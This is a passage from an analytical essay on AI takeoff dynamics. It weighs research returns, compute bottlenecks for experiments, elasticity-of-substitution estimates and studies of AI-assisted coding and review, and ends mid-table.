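- Some software improvements work well only with a lot of compute. Past growth in compute may therefore have made software research look more productive than it would be on fixed hardware.
- Most estimates ignore improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, which would make r higher.
- Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish in a field. If useful ideas also come from neighbouring fields, this count could make r either too high or too low.
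- A very capable AI researcher might do work that no number of mediocre ones could do. In that case, simply counting researchers would understate the benefit of better AI.

Researchers also disagree about whether one number is enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a stricter condition, that the returns from more efficient AI and the returns from more capable AI must both exceed 1.

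Even if we knew r exactly, we wouldn't know how fast progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculate that, on Ho and Whitfill's average figures, the pace of software progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But their calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is surprisingly large, since researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work.

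In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden make the much more cautious assumption that doubling research labour on fixed hardware makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. With this assumption, the same r of about 1.4 and the same starting pace, the tenfold acceleration takes about six years instead of a year and a half. People who agree on r can therefore expect very different takeoff speeds.

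### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden try to forecast the size of the whole acceleration. They imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but the same amount of compute.

They simulate what happens next many times, with different values for the quantities they are unsure about:

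| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r, on fixed hardware | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace | 11 years |

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happen in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. A year of progress here means the combined gains from software and hardware in a recent year, although all the progress in the simulations comes from software. Roughly three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either implausibly large efficiency gains or a major new paradigm.

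Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact figures, and several of the adjustments they make to estimate r are guesses. They start with 1.4, the figure for computer vision. They double it because better training also makes models more capable, and raise it to about 4 to include post-training. They then reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably get worse before AI can do all the research. A somewhat larger reduction would bring r below 1.

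Most of the speed in the forecast comes from the immediate eightfold jump rather than from later acceleration. At the median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and progress begins to slow again after a few tenfold improvements in efficiency.

That jump is also uncertain. In one small survey, five researchers estimated that this much AI labour would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Their average answer implies that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. Other methods gave estimates of 15, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would probably have found many of the easy improvements already. If research is 90% automated for a year first, part of the speed-up will happen before full automation.

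### A large speed-up without an explosion

Even if the loop dies out, progress could still be much faster than it was when people did the research. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, credits this point to Greenblatt and estimates the size of the effect.

More automation is expected to speed up progress for two reasons. First, research labour would grow faster. A company can hire only so many good researchers each year, but more compute lets it run more AI researchers and train better ones. Second, each software improvement helps produce further improvements, even if each round adds less than the last.

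The size of the second effect depends on r and on the labour weight, a, which measures how much research output depends on thinking rather than compute. In this calculation, r is the return to increasing labour and compute together. But better software directly increases only the supply of labour, so the return that matters for the loop is a × r. If this product is below 1, the loop multiplies the pace of software progress by

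1 / (1 − a × r).

An earlier version of Davidson's calculation used a = 0.5 and r = 4/3, so a × r is two thirds. If researchers improve software by 1%, the same chips provide 1% more research labour. That extra labour improves software by another 0.67%, which leads to another 0.44%, and so on. These improvements add up to 3%, so software progress becomes three times as fast.

The calculation also assumed that growth in compute would increase research labour twice as fast as before, while compute for experiments would keep growing at the old rate. Since labour and compute have equal weight, this speeds up software progress by a further factor of 1.5, making it 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and the other half continues at the old rate, total progress becomes 2.75 times as fast.

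These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If a × r is 0.5 instead of two thirds, software progress is 3 times as fast and total progress is twice as fast. Davidson's best guesses in the later calculator give similar speedups of 3.3 and 2.1 times, respectively. But if a × r is 0.9, the loop alone makes software progress ten times as fast. So a loop that falls just short of an explosion might look much like one for several years.

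Two to three years of progress per year would be at the low end of what most people call a fast takeoff. That pace would also depend on continued growth in compute. If a company automated its research just as it stopped getting many more chips, the feedback loop would gradually die out and progress would slow again. Even before then, slower growth in compute would reduce the underlying rate of progress that automation multiplies.

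### How much uplift would double the pace of progress

Companies have so far automated only part of their research. Published estimates of the uplift they would need to double the overall pace of AI progress range from about 5 times to about 40 times.

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5 times. He thinks a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about 8 times. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview says that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift the company had observed. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 4 times, so this implies about 40 times.

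In Greenblatt's calculation, if everyone at a company works L times as fast with the same compute, software progress becomes L^a times as fast, where a is the weight given to labour. Greenblatt uses a weight of 0.55, so a fourfold increase in working speed makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast. He also assumes that software accounts for two thirds of AI progress and that the rest comes from larger training runs, which don't get faster, so he thinks the same fourfold increase would make overall progress only 1.75 times as fast.

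The same formula shows how much the answer depends on these two assumptions:

| Labour weight | Speed-up of labour needed if software is two thirds of progress | Speed-up needed if software is half of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times | 39 times |

Most of the difference comes from the labour weight. If compute matters much more than labour, companies need an enormous increase in labour to make up for compute staying the same. Greenblatt considers any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With a weight of 0.3 and software responsible for half of progress, his formula gives almost exactly the figure that Anthropic's statement implies.

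This doesn't show that Anthropic made those assumptions, since the company hasn't published its model. Anthropic's survey figures may also overstate the gain in working speed, so a figure of 40 could correspond to a much smaller increase.

The choice between these conversions matters a great deal in practice. If a fivefold increase in working speed is enough to double the pace of AI progress, a company whose staff actually work four times as fast is close to doubling it. If doubling takes a fortyfold increase, the company could automate much more of its research and still see only a modest acceleration.

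### Accelerations that fade

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any increase in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration connects research to scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that the returns to research are about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The acceleration can then sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles the effective amount of research, which means each point must increase it by roughly 15% or more.

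The actual figure seems to have been lower so far. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude models gained 16 points. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, each point was worth about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think this is an overestimate. The calculation also assumes that research speeds up as much as people's productivity does, even though research needs compute too. If we apply Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, the figure falls to about 5%.

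This is some evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence against one later, because the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If the first 8 points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next 8 raised their productivity to 4 times its original level, the average would still be 9% per point, but the more recent points would be worth 14% each, almost enough to meet the condition. The threshold is also uncertain. It would be about 10% if the returns to research were 1.5 instead of 1.

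The acceleration may not last even if the condition is met once. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which they think is likely to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Progress may be very fast at first. But by Amdahl's law, improving that process alone can at most double the efficiency of training, even if the process ends up using almost no compute. Progress then stalls until AI can also improve the other process.

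A growth spurt can also end because one kind of improvement runs out. If a company's code already uses 50% of its chips' capacity, better code can at most double the speed. AI may be especially good at speeding up code, because it is easy to check whether a program has become faster. It is much harder to check whether a new model design will work well at a large scale.

Progress might keep accelerating in AI research but not in much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter for the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at optimising code while improving slowly at jobs where data is scarce or success is hard to measure. Whether this counted as a fast takeoff would depend on which abilities people measured.

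In other cases, progress would stop accelerating but stay fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord considers what happens if each generation of AI takes some minimum amount of time to produce. New generations could arrive faster and faster until each took only that minimum time. After that, they would arrive at a steady rate, though each might still be a large improvement on the last.

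Two of the researchers behind the economics paper later discussed these possibilities in a note for METR. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

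## Automated research held back by compute for experiments

AI systems could do nearly all the work of AI research and still spend most of their time waiting for experimental results. If a company suddenly had millions of AI researchers with ideas to test, they would all have to wait for the same chips.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. These interviews are the small survey that Davidson and Houlden later used in their forecast, and they concern the same imagined company, which has 30 fast-thinking AI copies of each employee. Most of the researchers said the main limit on progress at this company would be how long experiments take to run. One said a shortage of chips was already delaying experiments, so an enormous amount of extra thinking wouldn't produce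 an enormous speed-up.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Speed-up of experiments from running them at smaller scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years, 30 years in 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months, 10 years in 3 or 4 | "massively speeds things up" |
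| 5 | 3 years in 1, 10 years in 1 or 2 | 15% to 20% |

The five researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would fade. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about three times as fast. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time.

The interviewees also disagreed about small experiments. People usually test an idea on a small model first. These tests need little compute, and most of the effort goes into writing the code, so automated researchers could run many more of them. But some techniques fail on small models and work on large ones. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It may not improve GPT-2 at all, even though it works on GPT-4. Running a thousand more experiments on models like GPT-2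 would not have shown its value.

AI researchers might also choose better experiments. One interviewee thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that could pick them in advance would gain a lot. Another thought many people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

These are guesses by five people the interviewers knew professionally, who probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues. The scenario was also favourable, since the company's compute kept growing at its usual rate and the AI copies ran on their own extra chips. In practice, the copies might compete with the experiments for chips.

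### The ceiling on what labour can do

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that keeps the elasticity of substitution, σ, constant:

Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and a is the labour weight. We measure Y, L and K relative to their present levels, so all three start at 1.

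Suppose that labour becomes unlimited while compute stays at 1. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. The labour term disappears and leaves (1 − a)^(1/ρ), which we can also write as

maximum pace = (1 − a)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

No number of AI researchers could push progress past this ceiling, however clever or fast they were. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, because L^ρ grows without limit. There is also no ceiling when σ is exactly 1, because the formula then becomes the Cobb-Douglas function and the pace is L^a.

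With a labour weight of 0.5, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 16 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 30 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 240 times | No ceiling |

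The 900-fold column corresponds to the company in the interviews. The researchers' answers are consistent with σ between about 0.5 and 0.9, but the comparison is rough because the researchers were estimating overall progress with growing compute.

Looking at today's companies is not enough to determine σ. In the column for ten times the labour, the speed-up is 2.4 if σ is 0.7 and 3.2 if σ is 1, and errors in measuring uplift are easily larger than that difference. With unlimited labour, however, the speed-up is fivefold if σ is 0.7 and has no limit if σ is 1. The ceiling also depends on the labour weight: when σ is 0.8, it is about 4 if the weight is 0.3 and about 120 if the weight is 0.7.

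Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) examines economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing was low enough to stop a software intelligence explosion early. Other estimates imply a maximum speed-up of anywhere from about 2 to 100 times.

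Davidson gives good reasons not to rely on these numbers. The ratio of labour to capital often varies by only about a factor of two in these studies, but automated research could change it by a factor of hundreds or more. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Studies of longer periods find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production to suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since they would have to find out which new ways of working succeed, which may require experiments.

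Davidson thinks σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because a ceiling of less than 30 times seems too low to him. But this estimate depends on his judgement of how useful unlimited AI researchers would be. Someone who thinks they would be less useful could assume a lower ceiling and get a lower σ.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should respond by using far more compute per researcher if compute can easily replace thinking, but the ratio should barely change if research needs the two in fixed proportions. More precisely, if companies minimize costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per researcher by σ%.

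They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They then estimated σ twice, once with raw compute as the input to research and once with near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. Each near-frontier experiment needs more compute as the largest models grow.

| Data | σ if the input is compute | σ if the input is near-frontier experiments |
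|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimates of σ are far apart, at 2.58 and −0.10. The first means that labour can readily replace compute. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

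The same history can support both answers. As a simplified example, suppose a company keeps the same staff for several years while wages stay constant and the price of compute falls to a tenth. Its research compute and the size of its largest training run both grow a hundredfold. If the input is compute, a tenfold change in relative prices has led to a hundredfold change in compute per researcher, so σ is 2. But if the input is experiments at the frontier, each one now needs a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs just as many per researcher and has not replaced any with thinking despite the higher cost, so σ is 0.

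Whitfill and Wu also work out what different values of σ would mean for a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. An explosion requires r to be above 1 if σ is above 1, and a × r to be above 1 if σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed hardware eventually caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if software gets easier to improve as it gets better. But if software did get easier to improve, even a fixed staff of people could have set off an explosion, which seems unlikely.

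Accounting for the size of frontier models changed the estimate completely. If the compute version were right, this should have made no difference, so the change is some evidence for the experiments version.

However, the experiments version depends more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run depends on this ratio, so they in effect assumed that the number never changed. They warn that their estimate for this version could be badly wrong if it had changed.

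The ratio itself is also doubtful. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, so some of what the press report counted as training may have been experimentation. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the error was the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

The other data have gaps too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The result of the compute version also depends on how compute prices are calculated. Another method lowers σ to 0.89, which would bring back a ceiling, although a very high one of more than 300 times with a labour weight of 0.5.

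Both economists later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings on this question inconclusive. This seems right. The earlier study is most useful for showing that the answer depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues similarly say the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow this way, but that it is unclear whether they must.

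### Do experiments get cheaper as software improves?

Researchers need compute to run experiments, and better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company learns to train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Forethought's note argues that this undermines the whole objection, which relies on one of the inputs being fixed.

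If this reply is correct, it holds for any value of σ. If software becomes twice as efficient at both training and running models, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles too, regardless of how easily one input can replace the other. An explosion then requires only that r be above 1.

But companies usually use efficiency gains to make better models. For example, a company might use 10 units of compute for its largest training run and have another 100 units for experiments, each of which uses 1% as much compute as the largest run.

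| | Compute per experiment | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 0.1 units | 1,000 |
| Training becomes twice as efficient, and the company studies models of the same ability | 0.05 units | 2,000 |
| Training becomes twice as efficient, and the company uses the gain to train a better model with 10 units | 0.1 units | 1,000 |

In the last row, the company has better software but can't run more experiments than before at the scale it cares about. Each experiment now involves a more capable model, which uses up the compute that the software saves. If researchers need experiments of this kind, more efficient training doesn't shorten their wait for compute.

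The company could avoid this by pausing efforts to improve its largest models and continuing to reduce the compute needed for models of the same ability. This would let it run a rapidly growing number of equally capable AI researchers. It could then use the accumulated efficiency gains to train a much better model. This seems possible in principle, but the final step might be difficult because the company would have run few experiments at that scale.

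Davidson also argues that near-frontier experiments can't be such a tight limit, because software progress has not slowed down even though the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago. The number has fallen because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. The argument is fair for the field as a whole but weaker for a single company, which may have increased its budget for experiments along with its largest runs. Growth in the number of researchers may also have made up for some of the lost experiments.

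### Would today's balance be a coincidence?

Greenblatt's doubt that today's balance between labour and compute is special also applies to the formula. A low σ limits how much extra labour or extra compute can achieve without more of the other. A single slow researcher with today's chips who assumed that the two were in balance would conclude that even billions of brilliant colleagues could make progress only a few times faster, but real companies already far exceed that speedup.

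The formula gives sensible answers only if we know how scarce each input is initially. With a low σ, labour and compute can be in balance only over a narrow range. Since the two have grown at very different rates, it would be surprising if they were in balance today.

We can test this by running the formula backwards. Against the ten-million-fold growth in compute since 2012, Greenblatt guesses that research labour has grown perhaps a hundredfold, after allowing for its quality and for people duplicating each other's work. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight today:

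- If σ is 0.5, the weight of labour in 2012 was about 0.001%. Doubling the number of researchers would have achieved essentially nothing.
- If σ is 0.8, the weight of labour in 2012 was about 5%.
- If σ is 0.9, it was about 22%.

The result for 0.5 is very hard to believe, because good researchers were clearly valuable in 2012. The result for 0.8 is somewhat hard to believe, and the result for 0.9 is quite plausible. So Greenblatt's argument is strong evidence against a ceiling of 2 times but rather weak evidence against a ceiling in the hundreds.

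Davidson found the argument fairly convincing when the input is raw compute, but less so when it is experiments near the frontier. The number of such experiments a company can run has probably changed little or fallen slightly, so there is no ten-million-fold increase to explain. If labour and experiments had equal weight a decade ago, σ is 0.7, and labour has since grown between tenfold and a hundredfold, the weight of labour would now be between about an eighth and a quarter. Experiments would be the scarcer input, but extra researchers would still be worth having. This roughly matches accounts from people at AI companies, who complain about waiting for chips while their employers pay very high salaries for talent.

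The historical record therefore counts against a low σ for compute in general, but it is compatible with a low σ for near-frontier experiments.

### Improvements that appear only at large scale

The cost of large experiments matters only if researchers cannot learn everything from small ones. Some of the evidence that they cannot comes from studies of where past software progress came from.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that the efficiency of training language models improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold at small scale.

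Gundlach and colleagues then compared two whole designs at several sizes: the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8 times the LSTM's efficiency at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. They extended these trends to the compute that companies used in 2023 and estimated that the switch to Transformers alone improved efficiency by a factor of about 350.

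The switch from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling also mattered more at large scale. Both are rules for dividing compute between making a model larger and training it on more data. Companies had followed Kaplan scaling before researchers at DeepMind found the better Chinchilla rule in 2022. At 2023 levels of compute, the new rule made training about 3.7 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues account for a total improvement of about 3,360 times, and 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from these two changes. The same ideas would have given someone with a small computer only a modest gain.

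If compute stopped growing, the benefit of such changes would stop growing too, however many AI researchers a company had. The best ideas may also be hard to recognise without large experiments. An idea might do little for a small model, or even make it worse, and still be a major improvement for a frontier model.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Automated researchers could produce thousands of promising small-scale results, and the company would then need a lot of compute to find out which ones hold at large scale.

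But the study by Gundlach and colleagues is also evidence that small experiments can help predict what will work at larger scales. How results change with model size can reveal more than any one small result. Their largest model had fewer than 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet they could see that the Transformer improved faster with scale. An AI researcher in 2017 might have run the same small comparison, noticed the steeper trend, and predicted that Transformers would outperform the alternatives.

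The Kaplan scaling rule shows how extrapolating from smaller models can go wrong. Later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of those models, but they also found that the original team had left some parameters out of its count and used an unsuitable setting at the start of training. More careful researchers might have avoided the last two mistakes without any extra chips. Better thinking and larger experiments would both have helped, so I think the case illustrates why neither side can easily win the argument over whether compute holds back automated research.

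Extrapolation can remove the bottleneck only if AI researchers also keep getting better at it, so that they can learn from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest run. If they can always learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of that run, they can run a thousand times as many, but the number still doesn't grow as models improve. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged.

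The evidence that some improvements depend on scale is an extrapolation, because the experiments with LSTMs used at most roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a large training run in 2023. The study also didn't test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of recent software progress, and notes that models improved a lot in a year when training compute grew little. If AI researchers could make most of their gains by writing better training data and building better practice tasks, they might depend much less on large experiments.

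Davidson makes a more general version of this argument. AI researchers might improve the tools that models use, fine-tune models for particular jobs, or have large teams of AI systems produce high-quality work for the next model to learn from. For the argument to hold, only one of these routes has to avoid the compute bottleneck. However, a route that needs little compute may also bring limited gains, and would then produce only one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

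### How slow is slow?

If research effort can't grow any further and ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows down instead of staying at its maximum pace.

Suppose that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so that r is 1. A company then gets unlimited AI labour while its compute for experiments stays fixed, and experiments do not get cheaper. With a labour weight of 0.5, software would advance by the following amounts, measured in years of progress at the earlier pace:

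| σ | Ceiling | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 0.7 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 2.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 5.8 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

The ceiling has a large effect on the first year and almost none on later ones. Even with a ceiling of 512 times, the company makes about six years of software progress in the first year and then progresses more slowly than it did when people did the research. If σ is close to 0, automation brings no speed-up, and progress slows from the start because compute for experiments has stopped growing.

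If experiments instead need less compute as software improves, the pace would hold steady with r still at 1. A company with a ceiling of 16 times would then keep making 16 years of software progress per year until it approached the limits of what software can do. Whether experiments come to need less compute can therefore matter more than the exact value of σ.

Published forecasts differ less than the arguments might suggest. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that a company could increase its effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks and is sceptical of an explosion, but gives roughly a 15% chance of a similar increase in software efficiency within a year.

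A 100,000-fold improvement is a high threshold. It equals about ten years of progress if software efficiency triples every year, or five years if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for the recent pace. Someone who thinks compute will probably prevent an explosion of this size could still expect two or three years' worth of software progress in the first year after full automation.

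## Automated research held back by people, running costs, slow learning or choice

A company with plenty of chips for experiments could automate most of its research and still see little acceleration. The tasks left to people may delay the rest. AI researchers may cost too much to run in large numbers, or they may learn too slowly. The company may also decide to wait.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

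*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two ways that better AI speeds up AI research. AI can learn to do tasks that only people could do before, which raises f. It can also do its existing tasks with less compute, so the same chips supply more AI labour.

Most models treat one excellent researcher as equal to some number of mediocre ones. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

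In the model, a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips share the research. Here σ measures how easily one research task can make up for another, and it is below 1. If AI can do a share f of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research output rises to

(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could produce alone. When f is 80%, people have five times as much time for each task that remains. If σ is near 0, this is the whole gain, and the ceiling is 5 times, as under Amdahl's law. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. A company might run fifty versions of an experiment, for example, instead of having someone think hard about which version to run. This adds a further factor of about 12, so the ceiling is about 62 times.

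A company gets near the ceiling only if AI is cheap enough to run in large amounts. With f at 80%, the model gives these results:

| AI labour, compared with human labour | Research output if σ is near 0 | Research output if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 5 times | 33 times |
| 1,000 times | 5 times | 52 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 62 times |

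Raising f, the share of research tasks AI can do, adds little output if AI labour stays scarce. Suppose the AI running on the available chips supplies ten times as much labour as the staff. Raising f from 80% to 99% then increases output only from about 10 to 11 times what the staff would produce alone, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles both the labour that the chips can supply and the ceiling set by the human tasks. Very fast growth in one can't make up for slow growth in the other.

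### Heavy automation without an explosion

To see whether the conditions hold, Tadepalli needs to know how fast f is rising. No company publishes a detailed record of this, so he infers it from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. Given how long people take on METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If f were 80%, one doubling would raise it to 92%, and a second to 97%.

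Because the chips are fixed, the model includes only the growth in time horizons that comes from better software, about 46% of the total. Doubling cumulative research still raises the ceiling about elevenfold, far more than the condition requires.

The other condition is much closer to its threshold. On the central estimates, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. Doubling research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the required factor of 2.

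Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for these quantities:

| Conditions that hold | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Only the condition on the share of tasks | 37% |
| Only the condition on efficiency | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli points out that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, much of which is poor.

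In the 37% of cases, AI takes over tasks so quickly that the share people do keeps shrinking towards zero, and human work never becomes the lasting limit on progress. But each improvement takes more research to find than the last, and AI labour on a fixed stock of chips grows too slowly to keep up. The company's progress therefore slows even though nearly everything is automated.

The size of the slowdown varies a lot. If a doubling of research produces 0.9 doublings of efficiency, the pace eventually falls by about a fifth each time cumulative research grows tenfold. If it produces only half a doubling, the pace falls by about two thirds. Some of the 37% therefore slow only gradually and could include years of rapid progress, while others are much closer to a slow takeoff.

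The rate of efficiency progress is the weakest part of the calculation. One estimate, based on the prices of open models, implies that the compute needed to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate progress of about 9% a year, counting only improvements that help equally at every scale. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth have one.

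The condition on tasks may also be less likely to hold than it appears, because a task's length is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Deciding which of three experiments should get the chips might take a senior researcher ten minutes, yet people at OpenAI still mostly do this kind of work themselves. If short judgements like this are hard to automate, growth in time horizons will overstate growth in f.

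The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for any shortage of chips for testing ideas. But the model may understate the value of an AI with better research judgement than any person, because it counts such an AI only as doing an existing task more efficiently. The model also never reaches full automation, since some human work always remains.

### Code gets ahead of review and release

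Studies of programmers show what can happen when AI speeds up one stage of a job and people still do the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the code changes each engineer merged. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90% of all changes to AI.

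AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after the developers began using AI, their cautious estimate was a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened at about the same time for everyone, so AI or something else could have caused it.

Reviewers fell behind as the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. After a first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

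The company coped mainly by giving the reviewing to AI as well:

| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

A human bottleneck may therefore last only as long as a company insists on having people do the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but reversals reflect only mistakes that somebody notices fairly soon. Skipping review might do more harm in AI research, where a subtle error in training code could spoil an experiment without any visible failure.

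Public AI projects also provide some evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap. Among people who appear to run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

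The gain from AI can also shrink on the way from code to finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| Output per developer | With all three kinds of tool |
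|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
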